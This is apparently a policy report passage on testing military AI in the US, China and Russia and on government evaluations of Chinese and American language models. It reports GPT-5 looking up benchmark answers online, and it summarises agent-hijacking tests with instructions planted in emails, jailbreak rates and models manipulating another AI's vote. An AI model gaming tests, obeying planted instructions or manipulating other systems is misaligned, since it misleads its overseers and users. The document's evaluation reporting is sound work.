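The best evidence for fielding military AI quickly comes from Ukraine, where both sides jam the radio links used to steer drones. Software that guides a drone through the last part of its flight can keep it on target after the link fails. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that such autonomy could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. If soldiers wait a year for a perfectly tested version, the enemy will have changed its jamming by the time it arrives, and some soldiers may have died in the meantime, which would not appear in any test report.

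Deaths in war also support the case for caution. In Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The highly automated Patriot had classified the Tornado as an enemy missile. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft had performed poorly, and that exercises before the war had repeatedly shown this. The military had this evidence and deployed the system without fixing the problem, so more tests would not have saved the crews unless someone also had the authority to act on the results.

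In a June letter to the Pentagon, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) cited the risk of friendly fire in questioning the 90-day rewrite of Directive 3000.09. He also warned that the United States could lose access to foreign bases or airspace after an accident. That would give an enemy a reason to trick "hastily fielded systems" into causing one. This is a good argument for testing weapons against deception, especially those the United States uses close to its allies.

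How much testing a system needs depends on what happens when it makes a mistake. If a cheap drone misses a tank and hits an empty field, the army loses a drone and learns from the miss. If the drone mistakes an ally's vehicle for an enemy's, nobody can undo the harm, and a fleet running the same software may repeat the error. The Pentagon could reasonably send the drone to the front early with a human choosing each target, and let it choose targets on its own only after much harder tests.

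Speed and testing also conflict less than the argument implies. In 2025, during U.S. Navy trials off California, a drone boat stalled and another ran into it, according to Reuters. The trial damaged some boats, but it exposed the fault in peacetime, and engineers could start fixing it the next day. Fielding weapons quickly requires many such trials and people who can interpret the results quickly. The urgent waiver in Directive 3000.09 is therefore easier to defend than the cuts at DOT&E. A waiver speeds up one weapon in an emergency, and Congress hears about it, but halving the staff of the independent test office leaves fewer people to find the next fault in time.

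## What is known of military AI testing in China and Russia

The Pentagon publishes its rules for approving autonomous weapons but keeps most of the test results secret. China and Russia publish far less, so analysts have to rely on contracts, journal articles, speeches and weapon wreckage.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement notices | What the military wants and who wins the work | Whether the product works |
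| Military journals | Which problems officers and engineers discuss openly | What happens in secret programmes |
| Standards and regulations | What testers are supposed to do | Whether they do it |
| Official statements and parades | What a government wants others to believe | How often a weapon makes mistakes |
| Captured equipment | Which chips, sensors and software a weapon contains | Which tests came before its use |

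Contract notices are a large source of information on China's military AI. CSET, a technology research centre at Georgetown University, collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, awarded in 2023 and 2024. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations, and only 338 of these won more than one. The PLA needs common tests to compare products from so many occasional suppliers, but contract notices rarely show whether it has them.

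*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of PLA requests for proposals from the same two years, which show what the PLA wants from AI in areas such as command, surveillance and targeting. The Decoder, describing the same researchers' work, writes that the PLA is "testing" AI for tracking ships and finding targets, but a request for proposals is weak evidence of testing because it shows only that the PLA wanted to buy something. Similarly, the Taipei Times (2025) reports that Beihang University filed a patent for using DeepSeek to help drone swarms deal with small, slow aircraft, but the filing doesn't show that any such swarm exists.

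### China's rules for testing weapons

In February 2022 President Xi Jinping issued regulations on testing and assessing military equipment, according to Xinhua's *Xi signs order on military equipment assessment* (2022). Chan, in the South China Morning Post, quotes the Beijing military analyst Zhou Chenming as saying the main purpose was "to let the PLA make the final decision" as the user of the weapons. That should make it harder for a manufacturer to approve its own product. It does not protect against commanders who want a weapon so much that they fail to test it rigorously, a problem Congress tried to solve in the United States with the Pentagon's independent test office.

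China's national military standards carry the prefix GJB. Since October 2023, one of them, the Central Military Commission Equipment Development Department's *Requirements for equipment inspection and acceptance* (2023), has governed how the military checks equipment before accepting it. It covers equipment in general and is not specific to AI. It is unclear whether China has a GJB specifically for testing AI, because the military doesn't publish all of these standards. *Research on the standard system framework of intelligent weaponry* (Xu, 2020), by an engineer at a state defence electronics company, proposed a whole framework of standards for "intelligent" weapons, which suggests that much of it did not exist then.

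The most detailed public text, *Collaborative awareness, decision-making, and control for unmanned systems* (2025), is from outside the GJB system. It is a voluntary standard from the Chinese Institute of Command and Control (CICC), a professional society, and explains how to test teams of drones, ground vehicles and boats. Its drafters include China's flight test establishment and several universities, but also an agricultural company, so the standard is not purely military.

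Testers begin with a simulation, then connect real hardware to it, and finally run the machines outdoors against jamming and other interference. A team of machines must pass a review before moving to the next stage. The standard covers teams of two to more than twenty machines, communication delays of up to two seconds, and at least three conditions: a clear day, a rainy dusk and a foggy night. It calls for a test range at least two kilometres square, with hills, woods, a mock town and controlled water. Satellite photographs could help a foreign analyst find such a range, but would not show how the software scored there.

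The machines must also identify which objects are threats and what the enemy intends. Testers divide the number of correct identifications by the total. The correct answers come from experts or reliable intelligence. Establishing them is feasible in an exercise, where testers can ask the mock enemy what it was trying to do, but much harder in war.

CICC sets strict limits for the measuring equipment, which may lose no more than 1 percent of the data, but sets no pass mark for recognising threats or intentions. In what looks like a copying error, one table's entry for the recognition rate defines the number of targets recognised correctly as the total number present. Any competent tester would notice this, so the mistake suggests that few people had used the table before publication.

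### Too little data from real battles

China last fought a major war in 1979, so its military AI developers lack combat data. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviews 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and closely analyses the 59 that discuss obstacles to military AI. Some of the Chinese researchers complained that exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat, so software trained on data from them may behave differently in a war. Others pointed out that even data from a real battle would be hard to label, because nobody can be sure what happened. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy reported that the military still kept some of its data on paper.

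Existing test data don't always reach the people who need them. *Standardization Practice of Test Data Exchange and Sharing of Aviation Equipment*, by Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), most of them from a PLA unit, describes a type of aviation equipment that had produced a huge quantity of test data. Engineers struggled to share the data because nobody had clearly settled which data they could share or how to code them. The team wrote common rules and built a platform to fix this.

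In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) found that PLA researchers were still short of data on underwater operations and complex air combat in 2025. The PLA researchers proposed collecting more data, generating artificial data and designing algorithms that need less. Artificial data can help to train a weapon but are risky for testing it, because any feature of real combat missing from the simulation will be missing from both the training and the test.

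### What Chinese officers and engineers doubt

The writers Bresnick studied doubted that AI was reliable, predictable or controllable enough for war, and some feared it would kill civilians or friendly troops. They wrote that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every possible situation, that trials are expensive and can themselves be dangerous, and that China lacked standards to guide them. Several wanted dedicated test facilities for unmanned equipment. Most thought the United States was ahead.

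These doubts are good evidence that Chinese experts understand the problem, but they don't show how common it is. Of the 130 articles, 59 discussed obstacles. PLA affiliates wrote only 20 of those 59, and an officer who knew the results of secret tests could not have published them.

The complaints have changed slowly, as papers on drone swarms show. A swarm is hard to test because its behaviour emerges from many drones reacting to one another, so testing each drone separately can miss the most important failures.

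- Liang, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Review on Evaluation and Theoretical Methods of Unmanned Swarm Test*, mostly from the Air Force Engineering University, wrote that swarms go far beyond what traditional tests cover.
- Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024) found unclear measures, vague standards and backward methods.
- Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Testing Architecture of Intelligent Unmanned Systems Based on Parallel Battlefields*, still called traditional testing inadequate. They proposed linking physical trials to a virtual battlefield throughout a weapon's life.

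Other researchers are working on narrower solutions. Song, Luo and colleagues, a team that includes members of two PLA units, created test images that imitate rough seas, bad weather and deliberate attacks on an unmanned boat's recognition software (*Robustness Test and Evaluation Method of Unmanned Vessel Intelligent Recognition Algorithm*, 2024). Their approach closely resembles that of the Pentagon's JATIC tools. At the National University of Defense Technology, Wang Jingyu, Jiang Ping and colleagues (2025) developed a method for planning swarm trials on a budget, which looks for the test plans in which the swarm is most likely to complete its mission at a given cost. However, testers who want to find a weapon's limits also need trials that it will probably fail.

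The RAND study updates this picture with more than 100 articles and news items from January 2024 to July 2025, drawn partly from 16 journals. By then, PLA authors had begun to worry about hallucinations and about "information cocoons", in which commanders see only the options the software presents. They also feared that AI would make mistakes so unlike human ones that its users would overlook them. Wang and colleagues found only conceptual discussion of drones that cooperate without human direction, and no evidence of their use. They also found no article devoted to making military AI "politically reliable", although political content is central to China's approval of civilian chatbots.

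The two American studies seem to disagree about escalation, the danger that AI could turn a crisis into a war. Most of the authors Bresnick read discussed it, while Wang and colleagues at RAND found little about it and called it a possible blind spot. Different samples may explain this. Bresnick searched for articles that combined AI with terms such as "deterrence" and "strategic stability", whereas the RAND team read mainly engineering journals. The RAND team also acknowledges that the PLA may discuss such subjects in secret or leave them to civilian experts.

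It is unclear how much these doubts influence China's leaders. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that Xi's distrust of the PLA's competence led to both his purges of senior officers and the PLA's rapid turn to AI. If so, an officer who reports that the software is unreliable may struggle to be taken seriously.

### Russia's AI department and the war in Ukraine

Russia's declared policy is to keep a person in control. *Russian military debates AI development and use* (Bendett, 2023) describes having a "human-in-the-loop" as the defence ministry's guiding approach to research on AI and uncrewed systems. This principle doesn't define an acceptable error rate for testing. In 2023, Russia presented a concept for its forces' development and use of AI weapons at UN talks in Geneva, where it has long argued that existing international law is sufficient.

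Russian officials have announced the defense ministry's AI department at least three times. In May 2021 an official told TASS, the state news agency, that the department would exist by December, have its own budget, and act as a customer for AI. In August 2022 the ministry announced that it had created the department, according to C4ISRNET (2022). Two years later, according to Defense News (2024), a deputy prime minister announced that it was in place, but officials had still not said how much money it would get. In these accounts, the department's job is to order and develop AI weapons. As a customer, it has some reason to test what it buys, but it is also supposed to speed up the use of AI, so it is no substitute for an independent tester.

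The Russian defence expert Sergei Smyslov told Defense News that industry would use AI in fast systems "where errors are not so critical", such as missile defence, artillery shells and drones. This is a reasonable way to start if it means shooting at incoming missiles over empty land, but much less so where friendly or civilian aircraft are flying. In 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft.

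The war in Ukraine has pushed Russia to put AI into drones, command systems and air defence more quickly, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russia Capitalizes on Development of Artificial Intelligence in Its Military Strategy*. Some evidence comes from wreckage. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency said a Russian attack drone, the V2U, could find and choose targets by itself, using an Nvidia computing module. Ukraine has an interest in publicising this, partly because it wants tighter controls on chips, but others can check claims about hardware more easily than claims about intentions.

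Russia changes its drones every few months to get around new jamming, which leaves little time for a long series of formal tests. It has therefore probably sent some AI software to the front before testing it thoroughly. This is an inference from how quickly the drones change, and Russia could have run short tests first without outsiders knowing.

Combat also tests weapons, and more realistically than any range, but it produces poor measurements. If a unit launches 100 drones, hits 20 targets and publishes only those 20 videos, viewers see no misses. The unit itself may not know whether the other 80 failed because of their software, enemy jamming or gunfire, and it may never learn that a target it counted as a tank was a tractor.

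### What the governments have promised

China and Russia have not endorsed the Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which the United States launched in February 2023. The declaration is not legally binding, but it calls for states to test military AI rigorously throughout its life. More than 50 states have endorsed it.

A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) has lost support. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that more than 50 countries endorsed the first outcome document in The Hague in 2023 and more than 60 endorsed the second in Seoul in 2024. Only 40 had endorsed the third soon after the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain. Spain's Foreign Ministry, in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), now lists 45, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and Singapore. The United States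 endorsed the first two documents but is not on the list. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that tension between Washington and its European allies made some other countries hesitate.

| Commitment | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Launched it | No | No |
| REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | Yes | Yes | No |
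| REAIM, Seoul, 2024 | Yes | No | No |
| REAIM, A Coruña, 2026 | No | No | No |
| Human control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Not a party |

The last of these was a statement by Presidents Biden and Xi in Lima in November 2024. It matters because a mistake with nuclear weapons would be worse than any other, but it provides no way to check what either country's software does.

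Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* calls for a treaty at the United Nations. The United States supported a General Assembly resolution on these weapons in 2023 but joined Russia in opposing one in 2025. In separate talks in Geneva, under a convention on conventional weapons, nearly 130 countries agreed in September 2026 on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

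*UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that in November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged the convention's members to move towards a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". They instead agreed to more talks and set 2028 as the target for developing rules (AP, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia, and says it left open whether any rules would be binding. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can hold up an agreement.

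Chinese defence leaders have publicly committed to human control over weapons, but in 2022 China proposed banning only autonomous weapons that, among other things, nobody can switch off once they have started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would affect almost nothing that anyone plans to build.

Whether a country signed is therefore weak evidence of how good its testing is. The United States rejected the 2026 document but has published more about how it tests autonomous weapons than most of the countries that signed.

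### What secrecy doesn't prove

In a Lawfare interview, Bresnick explained that many Americans worry China will cut corners on testing in its hurry to catch up. Secrecy is weak evidence of this, because an army would hide good results as well as bad ones. An enemy could learn from a detailed test report in which weather, at what range and against which camouflage a weapon fails.

The effect of silence on a careful analyst can be calculated. Suppose the analyst starts out thinking that weak and strong testing are equally likely. Suppose also that an army with weak testing publishes nothing 95 percent of the time, and one with strong testing 90 percent. After seeing nothing published, the analyst should put the probability of weak testing at

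0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.51.

The percentages are invented, but the answer will stay close to the starting point whenever both kinds of army would be about equally secretive.

The same arithmetic also doesn't support the opposite inference, that a rich and secretive army must have excellent hidden tests. Chinese authors' complaints about paper records and missing standards are evidence against that view, but not decisive. Some of them may not know about the best programmes, and researchers who want money for test facilities have a reason to stress the shortage. But censorship also discourages them from describing the worst failures.

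Better evidence would come from behaviour that distinguishes armies that test well from those that don't. Wang and colleagues suggest tracking the PLA's field tests, exercises and deployments. If an army withdrew a drone after an exercise, changed its software and tried it again before sending it to more units, that would be stronger evidence of good testing than any declaration. A long series of similar accidents would suggest poor testing.

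American secrecy poses the same problem for an analyst in Beijing. The AUKUS partners, for example, published no error rates from their trials. An analyst who took this as proof of weak testing would make the same mistake that Americans risk making about China.

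## What countries find when they test each other's models

Civilian AI models are easier to compare than secret weapons. Chinese developers publish the parameters of many of their best models, so American testers can run them on their own computers. Chinese testers can use the leading American models only through online services, but they can still give those models the same tasks.

### CAISI's report on DeepSeek

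Trump's 2025 AI plan directed CAISI to publish evaluations of frontier models from China. CAISI published its report on DeepSeek on 30 September that year. The report covered three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). Of the American models, only gpt-oss is open-weight. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the 19 benchmarks included both public ones and private ones that CAISI built with universities and other agencies.

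The table combines NIST's figures with others from the full report, as relayed in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025).

| What CAISI measured | DeepSeek | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles solved (Cybench) | 40% (V3.1) | 74% (GPT-5) |
| Software faults fixed (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 63–67% |
| Agent obeys a planted instruction to steal login codes | 37% (R1) | 4% |
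| Model answers overtly malicious requests after a common jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% |
| Misleading Communist Party narratives echoed, in English | 5% (V3.1) | 2–3% |
| The same, in Chinese | 12% (V3.1) | 2–3% |

To test for "agent hijacking", a tester gives an agent an ordinary office task and plants an attacker's instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email. The score is the share of trials in which the agent obeys the attacker instead of its user. Across all these simulated tasks, agents built on R1-0528, which was DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to obey the attacker than agents built on American frontier models.

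The political test used 190 questions, according to iHLS's *Study Flags Security Gaps and CCP Alignment in Chinese DeepSeek AI Models*. In its summary, NIST emphasises that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many misleading narratives as the American ones. The ratio is large, but both numbers are small, and the finding is far weaker evidence of danger than the hijacking result.

CAISI also found that GPT-5-mini cost 35 percent less than V3.1 for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. DeepSeek's list prices were low, but Ticong reports that retries and extra steps used up much of the saving.

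### How far behind the Chinese models are

In December 2025 CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was the most capable Chinese model at the time but still trailed GPT-5 and Opus 4 on hacking and software engineering. Results in other subjects were mixed. Kimi scored 93.1 percent on one mathematics contest, against 91.8 percent for GPT-5, and beat Opus 4 on three of the eight benchmarks.

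CAISI first published an estimate of the overall gap in its May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its method comes from exam design. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI (2026) estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts ability to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by about ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. That 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. V4 Pro's ability was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, so CAISI put the gap at eight months.

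DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of only two months. CAISI's estimate is more credible because CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included two sets of tasks that were not public. On one of them, PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite a program in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent and V4 Pro 44 percent. But V4 Pro was never more than three points behind on the three mathematics contests, so the size of the gap depends on the task.

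| Chinese model | CAISI's report | Closest American match | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, from Z.ai | July 2026 | GPT-5.2 overall; Opus 4.6 for hacking | 6 months overall; 4 for hacking |
| Kimi K3, from Moonshot | July 2026, with UK AISI | No match given; well below the leaders in hacking | No estimate |

The gaps for GLM-5.2 are the time between the American model's release and the Chinese model's. They don't prove that China is catching up, because companies release models at irregular intervals and CAISI changed some of its benchmarks. GLM-5.2 looked much further behind when compared with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 earned 21 percent of the available points and Mythos earned 57 percent.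 As a rough cross-check, a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

GLM-5.2 also did better on security than earlier Chinese models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. When CAISI used software to design new attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as closed American ones. It refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but none of ten tasks that involved building an attack without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

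CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3 together and published their results on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot launched the model and before the date by which it had promised to release the weights. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) found that K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in The Last Ones, the British institute's simulated company network. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which is weak evidence of its reliability but shows that a downloadable model can take over a small, weakly defended network. On ExploitBench, it scored 32 percent, compared with an average of 76 percent for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

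K3 was the first Chinese model to receive a standalone assessment from UK AISI, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. Until 2026, the institute's published work had covered only American systems.

### What Chinese testers find in American models

The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published its first comparison, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, in July 2025. The paper covers 18 models, nine American, eight Chinese and one French. The laboratory ran some of its tests in Inspect, the British government's software. It sorted the results into a green zone for routine use, a yellow zone that calls for stronger safeguards, and a red zone in which development or deployment should stop.

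No model reached the red zone. Most reached the yellow zone for persuasion, but none did for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory could not rule out yellow for most models. A model's zone depended more on the type of risk and the model's reasoning ability than on its country of origin.

For version 1.5 of their report, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 32 hacking exercises. Some exercises had a single vulnerable machine. Others hid the vulnerable machine among secure ones, required several break-ins in sequence, or added a commercial-grade firewall. A model passed an exercise if it succeeded in any of five attempts. In a separate test, each model tried to manipulate how another AI model voted.

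| Model | Developer | Hacking score (0 to 1) | Success in manipulating votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 0.335 | 77.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 0.280 | 65.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | 0.190 | 87.5% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | ByteDance | 0.170 | 94.4% |
| GLM-4.7 | Z.ai | 0.166 | 83.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 0.161 | 92.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | MiniMax | 0.153 | 68.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | ByteDance | 0.075 | 91.7% |
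| Kimi K2 Instruct | Moonshot | 0.063 | 71.4% |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 0.012 | 79.2% |

The hacking scores call for some caution because the paper's text and detailed results conflict. According to the text, no model got past a firewall, but the detailed results show one success out of three each for Claude, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax. The text may be left over from an earlier version, since its conclusion still refers to seven models. If the text is right, Claude's score falls to about 0.27 and GPT-5.2's to about 0.21. They would still lead, but GPT-5.2 would be only just ahead of Qwen3-Max.

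Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, initially tracked models from 15 developers. It combines existing benchmarks of what a model can do with benchmarks of how well it refuses harmful requests or how honest it is. In *10 key insights*, which summarises results for the third quarter of 2025, Concordia reports that the GPT and Claude families had consistently low risk in the four areas it monitors: hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Risk from DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose and then fell in hacking, biology and chemistry. Loss-of-control risk rose sharply for xAI's Grok, as did biology risk for Tencent's Hunyuan. Only GPT and Claude models consistently scored above 80 out of 100 on a test that used 31 jailbreak methods.

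These results are good evidence that CAISI did not invent its main findings. A Chinese state-backed laboratory, which has little reason to favor American companies, also ranked an Anthropic and an OpenAI model first for hacking. Concordia also found their safeguards unusually strong. But neither comparison shows a general American advantage, because Grok, another American model, came last in the hacking exercises, and Concordia singled it out for rising risk.

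### Why fair testers can get different results

CAISI tested models under different conditions when it compared their safeguards. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers without any extra filters, but it reached the American models online, where their developers' filters can block a dangerous request or answer. Suppose two identical models each refuse 80 of 100 harmful requests. If a filter around one of them stops 15 of the remaining 20, testers will record 20 harmful answers from the unfiltered model and 5 from the filtered one, a fourfold difference due entirely to the filter.

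This method fairly compares what a criminal could get from each product, since anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can leave out the filters, but it is a poor way to compare how carefully Z.ai and OpenAI trained their models. CAISI also warns that Z.ai's own online service might give different results.

As it often does, CAISI ran the capability tests on versions of the American models with the outer filters switched off. A reader who combines the capability and refusal results will wrongly imagine that the public can get an American product that hacks as well as the unfiltered version and refuses as often as the filtered one.

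Choosing a different American model for comparison can reverse a result. In CAISI's Kimi report, DeepSeek V3.1 scored below GPT-5 on all eight benchmarks. It scored above gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, on six and below it only on the two hacking tests. The cost comparison also changed. In May 2026, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks.

The language a test uses matters most for political questions. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when the questions were in Chinese, but only 7 percent when they were in English. A tester who asked only in English would have judged the model fairly open about politics.

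Smaller details of the set-up can move scores too:

- CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for GLM-5.2's mathematics tests. Without it, the scores were 5 to 10 percent lower.
- GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24 percent in the joint report with UK AISI two weeks later.
- CAISI caught GPT-5 finding answers to Cybench puzzles online in three cases, and no DeepSeek model doing so. Cybench has 40 puzzles, so three solved entirely this way would add at most 7.5 points, far less than GPT-5's lead of 34 points over V3.1.
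- Anzen Research, a small independent auditor, found that some of Kimi K3's results on misaligned behaviour and persuasion changed several-fold between two configurations. Some of its refusal figures reflected the company hosting the model more than the model itself.

These details could change the order of models that score within a few points of each other, but they would not erase the large differences in the 2025 hijacking and jailbreak results.

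### Security research or trade policy

Commerce Secretary Lutnick used the DeepSeek report to argue that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Representative Darin LaHood hoped it would win support for banning DeepSeek from government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). A consultant quoted in the article called Chinese models "Huawei on steroids".

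Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* called the report industrial policy dressed up as science. Hartford makes AI models with the refusals removed and so has a stake in open models, but several of the objections are sound. CAISI did not test whether American models favour American political views, and outsiders can't repeat its private benchmarks. Its national security warnings could also lead readers to think that a downloaded model sends data to China, though the report gave no evidence of this. A company that runs the weights on its own computers avoids that risk, while one that uses DeepSeek's app does not.

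Other objections are weaker. The four American models that CAISI compared with DeepSeek included an open one, gpt-oss, though Hartford complains that there were none. The private benchmarks also help prevent inflated scores.

The best-developed defence comes from the Just Security article, by a former State Department official. It argues that a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allies, so the government should test more Chinese models, publish the results faster, and work jointly with other countries. Beijing would find it harder to dismiss a joint finding as protectionism. The article also answers Hartford's point that political bias is not a security flaw. It cites a finding by the American security firm CrowdStrike that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write seriously insecure code when a prompt mentioned subjects sensitive to the Communist Party.

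The article's defence is overstated in places. It says CAISI found political alignment increasing with every new Chinese model, in both English and Mandarin. But CAISI's report on Kimi K2 Thinking found that the model was less censored in English than DeepSeek's R1-0528. The article's claim that Chinese developers neither test rigorously nor publish much is also too sweeping, given MiniMax's disclosures about its M4 model.

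CAISI's later reports are better evidence against the charge of bias. They found V4 Pro cheap for its ability and GLM-5.2 hard to hijack, and a centre that wrote only to protect American sales would have left those findings out. The testing looks honest, but politics influences what the government chooses to test, publish and emphasise. According to the Just Security article, CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the Commerce Department held the results for months because its leaders could not decide what to do with them. CAISI also publishes far less about the weaknesses of new American models than about those of Chinese ones.

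The suspicion will be hard to remove because CAISI's parent department also controls trade restrictions. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the department had considered putting Chinese AI developers on its Entity List, which would in effect cut off American access without a licence. The Just Security article proposes using test results as the technical basis for restricting Chinese models. That would make restrictions less arbitrary, but also give officials who already favour a ban a reason to care about the results. Joint testing with UK AISI helps reduce the suspicion, since Britain has less to gain from protecting American companies.

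### Why a model's score is a poor grade for its regulator

Models from the same country differ too much for national rules to explain their scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 both come from U.S. companies, yet they scored 0.335 and 0.012 in the Shanghai hacking exercises. Concordia found that trends also differed among Chinese developers. The companies' spending, training data and priorities probably explain most of these differences.

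A high hacking score is also ambiguous. It may mean that a company is good at building models, but it does not show whether a government examined the model before release or could have blocked its release. Weak safeguards are somewhat more informative. K3 attempted attacks when asked, which shows that China's approval process did not ensure that the model would refuse. But that process governs services offered to the public in China, and the American and British testers were not using such a service.

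Regulation is most likely to affect a model's political answers. An answer that helps a model through China's filing process can count against it in CAISI's test. Moonshot may have trained Kimi with China's rules in mind, which would explain its higher score in Chinese, but Chinese-language training data could produce the same pattern without regulation.

Developers also change their practices for reasons unrelated to law. In November 2026, four months after CAISI's mixed verdict on GLM-5.2, Z.ai and Concordia AI published a joint plan for managing the risks of open-weight models, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). China's filing rules don't require such a plan. If the next GLM model refuses dangerous requests more often, the cause could be that plan, foreign customers, CAISI's criticism or pressure from Chinese officials, and the test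 score won't show which.

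## Whether test results carry across borders

Most governments can't test frontier models themselves, so they will have to rely on somebody else's results. Regulators of aircraft and medicines already do this under formal agreements. AI testers have no such agreement, although members of their international network have run joint practice tests since 2024.

### What aviation and medicines regulators settled first

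Under an agreement in force since 2011, the EU's aviation regulator accepts much of the work that the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does to certify American aircraft. The two sides have similar rules, examine the same design and know each other's procedures. The EU regulator can still review a design itself, as it did after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. It cleared the aircraft in January 2021, two months after the FAA.

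The EU and the United States also accept each other's inspections of medicine factories. American officials first assessed the inspectorates of all 28 countries then in the EU, finishing in July 2019. The agreement covers only whether a factory follows good practice, and each side still decides for itself whether to approve a drug.

Japan could similarly accept UK AISI's measurements and make its own decision about the risk. Its officials would first have to check that the British test covered the risk they care about. UK AISI's Zero Energy result, for example, concerns break-ins on a company network and doesn't show whether a model refuses requests in Japanese to help with fraud. The officials would also need to know which tools the testers used, how hard they tried, and whether Japanese customers get the same version of the model. Anthropic added a new filter to Fable 5 within weeks of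 its launch, so a report on the original safeguards would soon have been out of date.

A tester is hardest to trust when its test is secret. Foreign governments generally can't inspect the NSA's classified benchmark, and CEPA reports that they don't want to depend on classified American assessments.

Other countries can verify a warning more easily than a reassurance. A South Korean tester can try a jailbreak that UK AISI reports, but if UK AISI reports finding none, the tester has to trust that the British searched hard enough. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the British institute, told CEPA that he could imagine governments warning even China about catastrophic risks, such as a model that could help build a biological weapon.

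### What happened when institutes ran the same tests

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the network, now called NAAIMES, has published three joint exercises. The exercises were meant mainly to improve testing methods, so their reports contain little information about which model is safest.

| Exercise | Models | Subject | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
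| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | General knowledge, invented answers, several languages | United States, UK, Singapore |
| February 2025, languages | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Harmful requests and jailbreaks in ten languages | Singapore; Japan and Australia each repeated one language |
| July 2025, fraud and data leaks | Two unnamed models | Agents' behaviour in nine languages | Singapore; France and South Korea tried variations |
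| July 2025, hacking | Two unnamed open models | Two sets of hacking puzzles | UK, EU, Australia |

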